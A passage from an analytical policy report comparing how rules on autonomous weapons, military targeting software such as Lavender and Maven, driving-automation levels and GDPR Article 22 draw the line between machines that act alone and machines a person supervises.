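In November, the treaty's members had to decide what to do with the report. Jurist reports that they failed to agree on negotiating a binding treaty, because the convention works by consensus and the United States, Russia and others were opposed. Instead they gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of the 128 members as supporting a binding instrument or being open to one. For now, the definition is an agreed working text with no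 legal force, and paragraph 25 allows for later changes.

### Where support systems enter

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has compared autonomous weapons with targeting software in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025). The paper condenses several armed forces' doctrines into a four-phase cycle: commanders set goals, staff identify and list targets, forces carry out the attack, and analysts assess the results. In practice the phases overlap and repeat.

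Autonomous weapons work only in the third phase. Support systems can work in all four, although their use in the first, setting goals, is probably more aspiration than reality. In the second phase, software may infer that someone is a fighter because their movements and contacts resemble those of known fighters. It may also rank targets, suggest a bomb or estimate how many civilians an attack would endanger. In the third phase, it may track a target or recommend which weapon to use, and in the fourth it may estimate the damage.

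The decision to attack may originate in any of the first three phases, although the attack itself happens in the third. Blanchard and Bruun observe that software that ranks targets influences which ones its user sees and focuses on. The user is in a similar position to the benefits officer who sees only the files that a fraud score has pushed to the top. A definition that applies only once a weapon starts searching for its target does not cover the earlier step of compiling the target list.

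The definition also covers some weapons that few people have in mind when they worry about AI. The Phalanx gun, which the United States Navy has used since 1980, searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, assesses the threat, tracks it, fires and checks the result without an operator's input. It protects ships, usually in places without civilians. Some people class landmines as autonomous weapons, and the Geneva experts have generally not treated AI as a necessary feature of such weapons.

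### Patriot and the change of mode

A change of setting can turn the American Patriot air-defence system from a targeting-support system into an autonomous weapon, with the same radar, software and missiles. The system detects and selects aircraft or missiles in both its manual and auto-fire modes. An operator decides whether to engage the target in manual mode, while the system engages it independently in auto-fire mode. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the distinction has to depend on how forces are using a system at the time, including whether it is connected to a weapon and what approval it needs before it fires.

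The September text avoids the problem because it classifies a system by what it can do. On the chair's reading, a Patriot battery would meet the definition in either mode, because it can always be switched to auto-fire and can shoot down an aircraft with people aboard. This makes the rule harder to evade, but it also covers batteries whose operators approve every shot. The following table applies the September definition to several arrangements. The answers are interpretations of the text, not rulings by the experts.

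| Arrangement | Who picks the particular target? | Who decides to fire? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun defending a ship | System | System | Yes, if it can cause loss of life |
| Patriot in auto-fire mode | System | System | Yes |
| Patriot in manual mode | System, subject to the operator | Operator | Probably, since it can also fire alone |
| Missile homing on a truck its crew chose | Crew | Crew | No |
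| Software proposing people or buildings to bomb | Software, subject to an officer | Officer | No |

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one after the crew decided to fire and the other when the system fired automatically, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). In March, a battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and the crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. In April, another battery tracked what seemed to be a ballistic missile, and its commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. Because the system was in auto-fire mode, it launched, killing an American pilot.

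In the Tornado case, human approval did not prevent the error. In the later case, requiring approval might well have prevented it, because the crew had meant only to prepare, not to shoot. Two incidents are too few to establish which mode is safer, but a rule about auto-fire would have addressed only one of them.

### Lavender

Lavender is the best-known example of targeting software that the Geneva definition leaves out. Nearly all the figures about it come from one investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner, *Local Call*, in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza.

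According to these officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on Gaza's population and rated how likely each person was to belong to an armed group. At its peak, it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army approved wide use of its lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system right about 90% of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

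The 37,000 are people the system marked, not people the army attacked. If the 10% error rate held for all of them, the system marked about 3,700 wrongly. That estimate is rough because the error rate comes from a sample of a few hundred and depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The 20-second figure is one officer's account of their own practice, and other officers may have taken a different amount of time.

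A check of this kind would catch few errors. It would catch the system marking a woman by mistake, since the officers assumed that militants were men, but would miss a male civilian who had the same name as a fighter or had inherited a fighter's phone.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, telling journalists in 2024 that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. In June 2024 it also published an account of how it uses data technologies in intelligence work.

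Both sides therefore describe a system that informs human analysts, but they disagree about what it produced and how carefully the analysts checked it. Lavender was outside the Geneva definition under either account, whether analysts investigated every name thoroughly or spent 20 seconds on each.

Other software reportedly determined the time and place of attacks. Blanchard and Bruun's survey of reported uses describes a system called "Where's Daddy?", which used mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reached a given place. According to Abraham's sources, this place was often the family home. Together, the two systems would have supplied a name, an address and a time to strike, leaving one person to approve the attack and another to drop the bomb. A single weapon that carried out all these steps would have been a central subject of the Geneva talks.

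### Maven and the war with Iran

The United States' main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen and helps staff find targets and match weapons to them. NATO bought a version in 2025. US forces used Maven in the unusually large attack that opened the US and Israeli war with Iran on 28 February 2026.

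The American military reported that it had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In early March, the *Washington Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Maven had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The paper added that Maven did this with the help of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The military's figure is for targets struck, not targets Maven suggested, so it would be wrong to say that AI chose 1,000 targets in a day.

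A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that figure doesn't measure how long each review took, because many teams work in parallel and staff had prepared many of the targets before the war. Judging the reviews would require knowing how long officers spent on each suggestion, what other evidence they had, and how many they rejected. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces in the region, said in March that AI tools had shortened some work from hours or days to seconds, and that humans always made the final decision on what to shoot. Both statements can be true, but an autonomy trigger depends only on whether humans make the final decision, not on how much the tools speed up the work.

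### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' primary school next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported well over 100 deaths, most of them children. On 11 March the *New York Times* reported that an American military inquiry had preliminarily found that United States forces hit the school by mistake while attacking the base, because they relied on outdated intelligence that treated the building as part of the base.

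The strike, the deaths of children and the school's location are well established. The finding about outdated data is strong evidence of the cause, although it was preliminary and was made public by unnamed officials. AI's role is disputed. Officials quoted in the same report thought human error was more likely than a fault in new technology. Democrats in Congress wrote to the Pentagon that month to ask whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target.

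A targeting error caused by old data can also involve AI. Software can carry an outdated database entry onto a target list without anyone rechecking it, and a faster process leaves less time to notice that a military building has become a school. But people made such mistakes long before they had this software. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff mistook it for their intended target and databases failed to reveal the error. The reported findings on Minab did not show that an AI system had caused or worsened the mistake there.

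An autonomy trigger would not have applied to the strike, whatever part AI played, because people ordered it. An influence trigger would have applied only if software had shaped the choice of target. A rule requiring forces to recheck old target data before an attack would have addressed the reported error directly, without defining AI.

### What AI companies refuse to supply

The line between weapons and support also appears in AI companies' dealings with the military. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, but accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence.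 In response, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

OpenAI then announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said ruled out using its models to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language it published was narrower, barring the models from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The restriction therefore depends partly on a policy that the Pentagon can change.

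Anthropic's refusal still allowed a great deal of military work. Amodei's statement listed intelligence analysis and operational planning as uses the company already supported, and the reports about Maven in Iran appeared within a week. The position is consistent if the worry is that an unreliable model might fire at the wrong person with nobody there to stop it. But the same unreliability also matters when a model ranks targets for an officer, where the safeguard depends on how well the officer reviews the ranking.

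### The case for a narrow definition

There is good reason to treat autonomous weapons separately, because they cause harm directly. If one mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something prevents it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that when a support system makes the same mistake, nobody is harmed unless a person believes the output and acts on it. That person has a chance to compare the output with other evidence, ask a colleague or wait.

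How much protection human review offers depends on how officers carry it out. Time pressure, which made people rely more on automated advice in the experiments described earlier, is common in war. If officers approve almost every target within seconds, a targeting-support system can lead to harm almost as directly as an autonomous weapon. Still, a commander can order a longer review of a target list, whereas a weapon that has lost its radio link may be beyond anyone's control.

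The law of armed conflict also treats autonomous weapons and targeting-support systems differently. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. This duty applies whether an officer relies on software or an informant, so using a machine's advice leaves no gap in the rules. An officer who approved a strike after a 20-second check, when there was time for a proper one, may have broken existing law.

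That duty is harder to meet with an autonomous weapon. Sari divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and establishing which particular person or object is the target. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that an operator who has chosen the target can finish all of this before launching the weapon. An operator who sends a weapon to find its own target can decide beforehand what category of target is lawful and how certain the identification must be, but the weapon establishes which object it will attack only after launch. The operator therefore can't fully discharge the duty at activation, a legal difference that follows from autonomy itself. The ICRC holds that the operator must do so by then, which would make many uses of such weapons unlawful.

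The argument from existing law is weaker on enforcement. To show that an officer did too little, an investigator needs to know what the software displayed, what else was available and how long the officer looked. Armed forces keep such records secret, if they keep them at all. The general duty also sets no minimum time for a review and does not require an army to measure how often its staff catch the software's errors. Support systems may therefore need more detailed rules even if existing law covers all conduct involving them.

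A broader definition could also weaken the rules. Much military software contributes to attacks, including programs for mapping, weather forecasting and aircraft scheduling. A single set of rules for all of it would either be excessive for these programs or do little to restrict machines that kill unaided. Some support systems may protect civilians by mapping hospitals and water pipes or improving estimates of the harm an attack would cause. Restricting the whole class could discourage their use.

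Diplomats' more immediate concern is that a proposal to include intelligence software, which is more secret than weapons and more widely used, would give reluctant states another reason to object. Every member can block a consensus. The experts held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, and were still arguing about single words of the definition in the last week. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The difficulty of reaching consensus is a strong argument for keeping weapons and targeting software apart in these talks, but it doesn't show that the software is less dangerous.

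### Three options for states

Blanchard and Bruun describe three ways states could deal with support systems: include them in the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these, and that the choice will depend on what states and institutions are willing to do.

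Including support systems in the existing talks would draw on years of work on human judgement, testing and responsibility. It would also suit systems like Patriot, which belong to both categories. However, the experts have only until the end of 2028 to draft their instrument, and would probably have to reopen the definition. A weapons convention is also poorly suited to settling the questions of human rights law that support systems raise, such as those about the mass surveillance that supplies their data.

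A separate process could cover the whole targeting cycle, including the quality of the data and the time allowed for review. It would have to begin without an agreed definition or a timetable, and smaller countries might struggle to send experts to both sets of meetings. States would also have to decide which process covers a system whose category changes with its operating mode, or risk neither process covering it.

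Adopting no specific rules demands the least of states and leaves armed forces free to adapt as the technology changes. States would rely on the existing law of armed conflict and on voluntary commitments, such as the American-led political declaration on military AI of 2023. Civilian regulation would help little, since even the European Union's AI Act excludes military systems. Each army would decide for itself how long an officer must review a named target before approving an attack, and outsiders would usually learn what it had decided only through leaks.

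Whichever option states choose, Blanchard and Bruun want them to commission research on the problems that talks about autonomous weapons have neglected. Armed forces could do some of this research themselves by planting known errors in training exercises.

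## Driving automation levels and supervised driver assistance

The Geneva definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the system can do. Vehicle regulators also separate machines that act alone from machines that a person supervises, but many of them classify a machine by what its maker intends. A system that steers, brakes and turns across traffic for an hour without help still counts as driver assistance if its maker designed it for a driver to supervise. In much of the United States, a car with such a system does not need the permits and some of the crash reports that driverless cars require.

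The distinction comes from J3016, a standard published by SAE International, a professional association of vehicle engineers. J3016 gives the industry a shared vocabulary, which legislators later used as an autonomy trigger.

### Six levels of driving

J3016 divides driving into three jobs: steering and controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, and taking over when the system can't continue. Its six levels describe who does each job while a feature is switched on.

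| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Person | Person | Person |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, person does the other | Person | Person |
| 2, partial automation | System | Person | Person |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |
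| 5, full automation | System | System | System |

A Level 4 feature works only within its *operational design domain*, which is the range of roads, speeds and weather its maker designed it for. That might be one city in good weather. A Level 5 feature would work everywhere. Engineers call features at Levels 3 to 5 *automated driving systems*.

A car may make exactly the same movements at Levels 2 and 3, but a Level 2 driver must watch the road all the time, while a Level 3 driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. This matters legally because it affects who counts as driving when a crash happens. As *Driving Automation Definitions* explains, someone whom the maker expects to pay attention is still driving, however much the car does. At Level 3 the maker has told the person that they need not watch, so it is much harder to blame them for a hazard they did not see. A Level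 2 driver is a switch in Baum and Laux's sense, because the car carries on if the driver does nothing.

The level also depends on design intent. A prototype robotaxi with a safety driver is Level 4 because its developer is building it to drive alone, even though the safety driver does the same job as a Level 2 driver. A police officer watching the two cars pass could not tell which one was Level 4. *Driving Automation Definitions* calls the level the developer's promise to the public about what a feature can do.

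The levels do not rank safety. Automatic emergency braking, which has better evidence of preventing crashes than any Level 2 system, counts as Level 0 because it acts only for a moment. The levels also do not follow the order in which the technology developed. Brad Templeton, a consultant who worked on Google's early self-driving car, points out in Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE’s “levels” of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018) that a driverless shuttle with no controls inside went on sale before Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Partly at Templeton's urging, SAE later added a note to the standard saying that the numbers do not imply an order. Templeton also objects more broadly that the levels define a car by the human's role in it, much as people once defined the "horseless carriage" by its lack of a horse.

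### How the levels became a trigger

The first American law on self-driving cars, passed in Nevada, did not cover supervised systems. Robohub recounts that while Google was pressing the state to pass it, established carmakers insisted that the law had nothing to do with them, and it exempted their driver-assistance projects.

California's permit rules similarly cover Levels 3 to 5, and state law excludes driver assistance that needs a person's active control or monitoring. A company selling a Level 2 system therefore needs no permit under these rules. A company with an automated car needs one permit to test it with a safety driver, another to test it without one, and a third to offer it to the public. Since July 2026, the police have also been able to issue the company a notice of noncompliance when a car with nobody at the wheel breaks a traffic law.

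Federal law does not require government approval before sale at any level of automation, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses the levels to decide which crashes companies must report. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to the manufacturers and operators it names, and covers crashes in which the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For both Level 2 and automated driving systems, companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, they must also report crashes that lead to a vehicle being towed, and many that only damage property.

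NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* sets stricter criteria for automated driving systems than for Level 2 systems because of their higher level of automation. The 2025 amendment widened the gap by no longer requiring reports of Level 2 crashes in which the only qualifying event was a tow-away. It also gave companies five days, instead of one, to report the worst crashes. NHTSA estimates in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that reporting now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. It has asked to keep collecting the reports for another three years.

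Supporters of the change wanted to reduce the amount of trivial data that regulators process. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *Self-Driving Cars Have New Rules in the U.S. Here’s Why That Matters* feared that researchers would lose early signs of a pattern. The vast majority of systems in use that the order covers are Level 2, so the lighter duty applies to most of the cars.

New federal work also focuses on cars without a supervising driver. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. The Department of Transportation has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

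The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use SAE's numbers but makes nearly the same distinction. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings to intervene immediately. The government may authorise a vehicle that can do this safely and legally. An authorised company is then responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the self-driving feature is on. With a supervised system, the driver stays fully responsible, but the Act makes it an offence to market such a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it drives itself. In 2025 the government said it would implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027.

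### Regulating Level 2 directly

Unlike California's permits, UN Regulation 171 applies specifically to systems that are not autonomous in the legal sense because a driver supervises them. European countries, Japan and others use United Nations vehicle regulations to approve cars before sale. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, requires the car to check that the driver is engaged, give escalating warnings if not, and lock the driver out of the system after repeated inattention. The maker must also monitor how the system performs after sale and report safety problems.

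On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved Tesla's "FSD (Supervised)", short for Full Self-Driving, partly through a European Union exemption for technology that does not fit the harmonised rules. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objects in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* that this allows hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads, with the car starting manoeuvres itself, which goes beyond what Regulation 171 permits. ETSC also objects that authorising the system across the Union would oblige the European Commission to work towards changing the regulation to match. RDW says that the car "is not self-driving", that the system tracks the driver's eyes, and that the driver remains legally responsible.

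Britain and Japan have asked to pause work on extending the regulation while countries gain experience with the systems it already allows. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported in November that the EU had moved its next meeting on Tesla's system to 15 December. A vote is possible then, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), which notes that Tesla now calls the product "Tesla Assisted Driving".

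Driverless cars face a heavier burden of proof under separate United Nations rules. The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first international rules for them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require a *safety case*, a documented, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the proposal's other main requirements: a safety management system, monitoring after the cars are in use, and virtual, track and road tests.

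### The same software under two sets of duties

Suppose a company sells driving software to car owners in California as a supervised Level 2 system and runs nearly the same software in driverless taxis there. The main duties for the two uses differ as follows.

| Duty | Supervised Level 2 | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Get a state permit for automated driving | No | Yes |
| Report a death, hospital trip, air-bag deployment or collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | Yes, within five days | Yes, within five days |
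| Report a crash only because a vehicle was towed | No | Yes, within five days |
| Report a crash only because damage exceeded $1,000 | No | Yes, in the following month |
| Recall the software if it has a safety defect | Yes | Yes |
| Answer for a traffic violation | The driver | The company |

If the software misjudges a gap and scrapes a parked van, causing $4,000 of damage, the company must report the crash to NHTSA if the car is a taxi but not if it belongs to a customer. The software made the same mistake in both cases. The permit requirements differ even more, because they apply before any crash. The taxi company must also get permission from California's utilities regulator to carry paying passengers.

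Tesla's business resembles this example. It sells FSD (Supervised) as Level 2 and also runs a robotaxi service, whose crashes it reports under the stricter category. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four new reports of this kind in July, one of them classified as a collision involving a remote operator. So a "driverless" car's crash may still involve a human operator, in that case one outside the car.

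A reasonable explanation for treating the two versions differently is that an owner who is watching may brake before the car reaches the van, while an empty taxi has only its software and perhaps a remote operator. If owners caught nearly every mistake, the lighter duties would match the lower risk. The table's first column depends on the assumption that they do, which neither the federal order nor the permit rules test.

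### The Level 2 loophole

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that companies exploit this difference. In *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), he says the industry promotes J3016 as a basis for safety law, although it is explicitly not a safety standard, and uses the "Level 2 loophole" to put what are really autonomous test vehicles on public roads. A company developing a robotaxi can install unfinished software in customers' cars and call it Level 2. The rules on testing then do not apply, and the customers do a test driver's work without the training.

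The federal reporting order partly addresses this problem by treating a prototype as an automated driving system if its maker intends the mature version to be one, whether or not a safety driver is present. But this test still depends on the maker's intention, and a company can say the finished product will always need supervision. Tesla told California's regulator that its city-driving feature was Level 2 while selling it under the name "Full Self-Driving".

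In 2021, Koopman proposed a remedy that would separate finished systems from test platforms. Finished systems that work like an advanced cruise control would stay under ordinary vehicle regulation. Test platforms would have to follow J3018, a different SAE document on testing automated vehicles safely on public roads.

In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), Koopman proposes a simpler line based on whether a feature can change roads. A Level 2 feature that can turn at an intersection or take a motorway exit would be defined as "Level 2+" and regulated together with Level 3. A feature that only follows one road, even if it changes lanes, would stay at Level 2. Koopman argues that a car which drives almost perfectly for hours will lull its driver, who will then react slowly when it fails. The car should therefore keep everyone safe until the driver has had time to re-engage,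 which might take 10 or 30 seconds. This requirement is closer to what people expect of Level 3.

This line is easier to check than the current one, which depends on the maker's intent, because an inspector can see whether a car turns at a junction. However, it would miss some of the worst known failures. Ford's BlueCruise was engaged in two fatal motorway crashes in 2024, but it would have remained ordinary Level 2 because it was a lane-following system. Koopman accepts that such systems also cause inattention, but would address this separately, with cameras that monitor the driver and software that stops the system from engaging on roads it was not designed for. J3016 makes the road restriction optional.

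Grouping Level 2+ with Level 3 could also force some products off the market. Level 3 rules are written for systems that let the driver safely look away, and a system that still needs constant correction could not meet them. Koopman would probably welcome the removal of such products. It could increase or reduce road deaths, depending on how safe the supervised systems are.

### Federal investigations

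Supervised systems in the United States are still subject to oversight, because NHTSA can investigate safety defects and seek a recall at any level of automation. It closed its longest investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, after Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on driver attention. In 59 of the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten.

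Two later investigations concern FSD. EVXL's *Tesla vs. UNECE* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened one in October 2025, covering 2.9 million cars, after 58 reports of traffic violations, 14 of them involving crashes. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), in which the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 relays reporting by the website Electrek, says the other concerns poor visibility and covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of them fatal. That investigation has reached the stage at which NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. NHTSA has also asked about 15 marketing claims and about a 2024 change that turned the reduced-performance warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. Drivers can only supervise the system effectively if they know when its performance has dropped.

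Besides Tesla, comma.ai is also under investigation. In September 2026, NHTSA opened a case on openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to their cars with a comma.ai device. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the crashes also injured 11 people and that in all five, the car hit a stopped vehicle.

The crash reports companies file are often hard to interpret. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025, in Florida and Arizona, in which a Tesla stood still in a live freeway lane with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles struck both cars, and both drivers died. The software may have stopped for no reason, or a driver may have become unresponsive and the car halted as designed. Tesla redacted the narrative, the software version and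 whether the car was within its operating domain, which are the three items the federal order lets companies claim as confidential. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further cases in November and raises the same concern about redacted records.

A system can also be engaged without causing the crash. In Texas, a Tesla driver crashed into a home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

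### Ford BlueCruise

The NTSB has investigated two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stopped Honda on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. On 3 March, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in a work zone in Philadelphia, killing both of their drivers. The NTSB's *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026) found that neither the Mach-E drivers nor their cars braked or steered just before either crash.

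The board concluded that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes. It also listed alcohol-impaired driving among the safety issues. Newsday reports that prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence. In the Texas crash, another motorist told investigators that the stopped car's tail lights and hazard lights were off. In a statement quoted by ArcaMax, Ford replied that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise and that alcohol was a key factor.

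Ford's reply and the board's finding are compatible, because a system can work as designed and still be dangerous if it relies on an alert driver but does not detect when the driver is inattentive. In *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, the NTSB therefore asks NHTSA to require cameras that can distinguish a glance at the road from a glance at a phone held in front of it, and that can detect many short distractions that add up. The board also wants Ford to make automatic emergency braking a condition of using BlueCruise and to limit how far the system can exceed safe speeds. None of these measures would require reclassifying the car. The board blames the lack of federal guidance on Level 2 for gaps in all these areas. In 2017, it first asked six carmakers for better ways to sense a driver's engagement.

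### Why crash counts mislead

The number of crashes that companies report to NHTSA can't show which system is safer, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA also warns that companies differ greatly in how they learn about crashes. A maker whose cars have a good data link learns within moments that an air bag has gone off, while another may know nothing until a customer complains. The NTSB found that Ford had no mechanism for learning of the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes.

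A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Company A's customers drive a billion miles with its system engaged and have 100 reportable crashes, and the company learns of 90. Company B's customers drive 200 million miles with its system engaged and have 40, but the company learns of only 8.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported | 90 | 8 |
| Reported crashes per 100 million miles | 9 | 4 |
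| Actual crashes per 100 million miles | 10 | 20 |

Company B's system crashes twice as often per mile but looks far safer in the reports. Publishing the mileage would reduce this distortion, but removing it would also require both companies to detect crashes equally well. This is why the NTSB wants new Level 2 cars to notify their makers of crashes automatically.

Comparing Level 2 cars with driverless cars is harder still. Companies must report many minor collisions only if the car is driverless, and some filed reports under the wrong category before 2025. Level 2 cars also tend to do more of their automated driving on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than cities.

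### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Insurance research avoids some of these problems because it compares similar cars with and without a system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have made this comparison for Nissan and BMW cars. An early HLDI bulletin concluded that Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, was preventing crashes.

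Later work cast doubt on that conclusion. In the IIHS study *Convenience or safety system?*, Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT had 26% fewer rear-end crashes on limited-access roads such as motorways than Rogues with emergency braking alone. But they had 43% fewer on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers would rarely have used the system. Something else about the cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference. For example, the cars with ProPILOT generally had better headlights, which may be why they drifted out of their lanes less often in the dark.

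The pattern was similar in claims for damage to other people's vehicles and property. CleanTechnica (2024) reports that these claims were 8% lower for Rogues with collision warnings and emergency braking, and that ProPILOT brought no further reduction. IIHS president David Harkey calls partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024).

These studies do not show that partial automation is dangerous either. If it had made drivers much worse, the equipped cars should have had more crashes, although a modest effect could go undetected when people use a system for only part of their driving. The cars are also several years old, and their systems followed lanes but did not turn at junctions. Newer systems do more of the driving, so they may prevent more human errors but also cause more inattention.

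### The driver as a safeguard

The main defence of lighter rules for Level 2 is that a supervising driver is a real safeguard. People see things that cameras miss. When a driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, no crash report is filed, so published reports cover only the cases where supervision failed. The driver is also clearly responsible, so the police know whom to charge and insurers know whose policy applies without anyone having to examine the car's code.

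The second part of this defence is stronger than the first. In Philadelphia, prosecutors could bring a case without first deciding whether BlueCruise was defective. But holding drivers responsible does not ensure that they stay attentive, and the NTSB found that they can stop paying attention to the road for long periods. It found the same problem among the safety drivers who supervise prototypes, although watching the system is their job. The IIHS tested carmakers' safeguards for keeping drivers engaged and concluded in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* that they were not robust enough.

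When the agency in the earlier example improved its software, fewer errors went uncaught even though staff caught a smaller share of them. With cars, the number of uncaught errors could rise. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and drivers catch 99.9% of them, leaving one uncaught mistake per million miles. An update then makes mistakes ten times rarer, but drivers catch only 98% of them, leaving two uncaught per million miles. The update would have made the roads safer if drivers had still caught more than 99%. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies has the data to supply real ones.

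Regulators can keep the driver responsible and still require the carmaker to prove that drivers supervise well enough. Regulation 171 is a step towards this because it requires the car to monitor the driver. Outsiders would also need to see the evidence. The Dutch approval is a poor precedent for that, because Popa reports that RDW kept its safety review of Tesla's system secret at the company's request.

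## "Solely automated" decisions in European data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Whether it applies depends on how an organisation reached a particular decision, whereas many driving rules classify a system by what its maker intends.

### Two conditions and what follows from them

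The article's two conditions concern autonomy and effect. Losing a welfare benefit is a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of decisions the article covers: automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) counts a third condition, that there must be a "decision" at all, and the outcome of one of its most important cases on the article depended on this condition.

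When the conditions are met, the GDPR prohibits the decision by default, even if the person does not object. The decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. It must also tell them that it uses automated decision-making and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

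A single human step can remove all of this. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with its own software.

| Applicant's position under the GDPR | Software refuses the loan | Employee reviews the score and refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Bank needs one of the three exceptions | Yes | No |
| Right to human intervention and to contest the refusal | Yes, under contract or consent | No |
| Guaranteed information about the software's logic | Yes | No |
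| Right to see the personal data the bank holds | Yes | Yes |
| Bank must have a lawful basis and keep data accurate | Yes | Yes |

It also matters when the human is involved. An applicant refused by a bank's software alone can demand that a person review the decision, and can explain to that person that an unpaid debt belongs to somebody with the same name. If an employee reviews the score before the refusal, Article 22 no longer gives the applicant that right, and the employee may never hear about the mix-up.

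### The SCHUFA judgment

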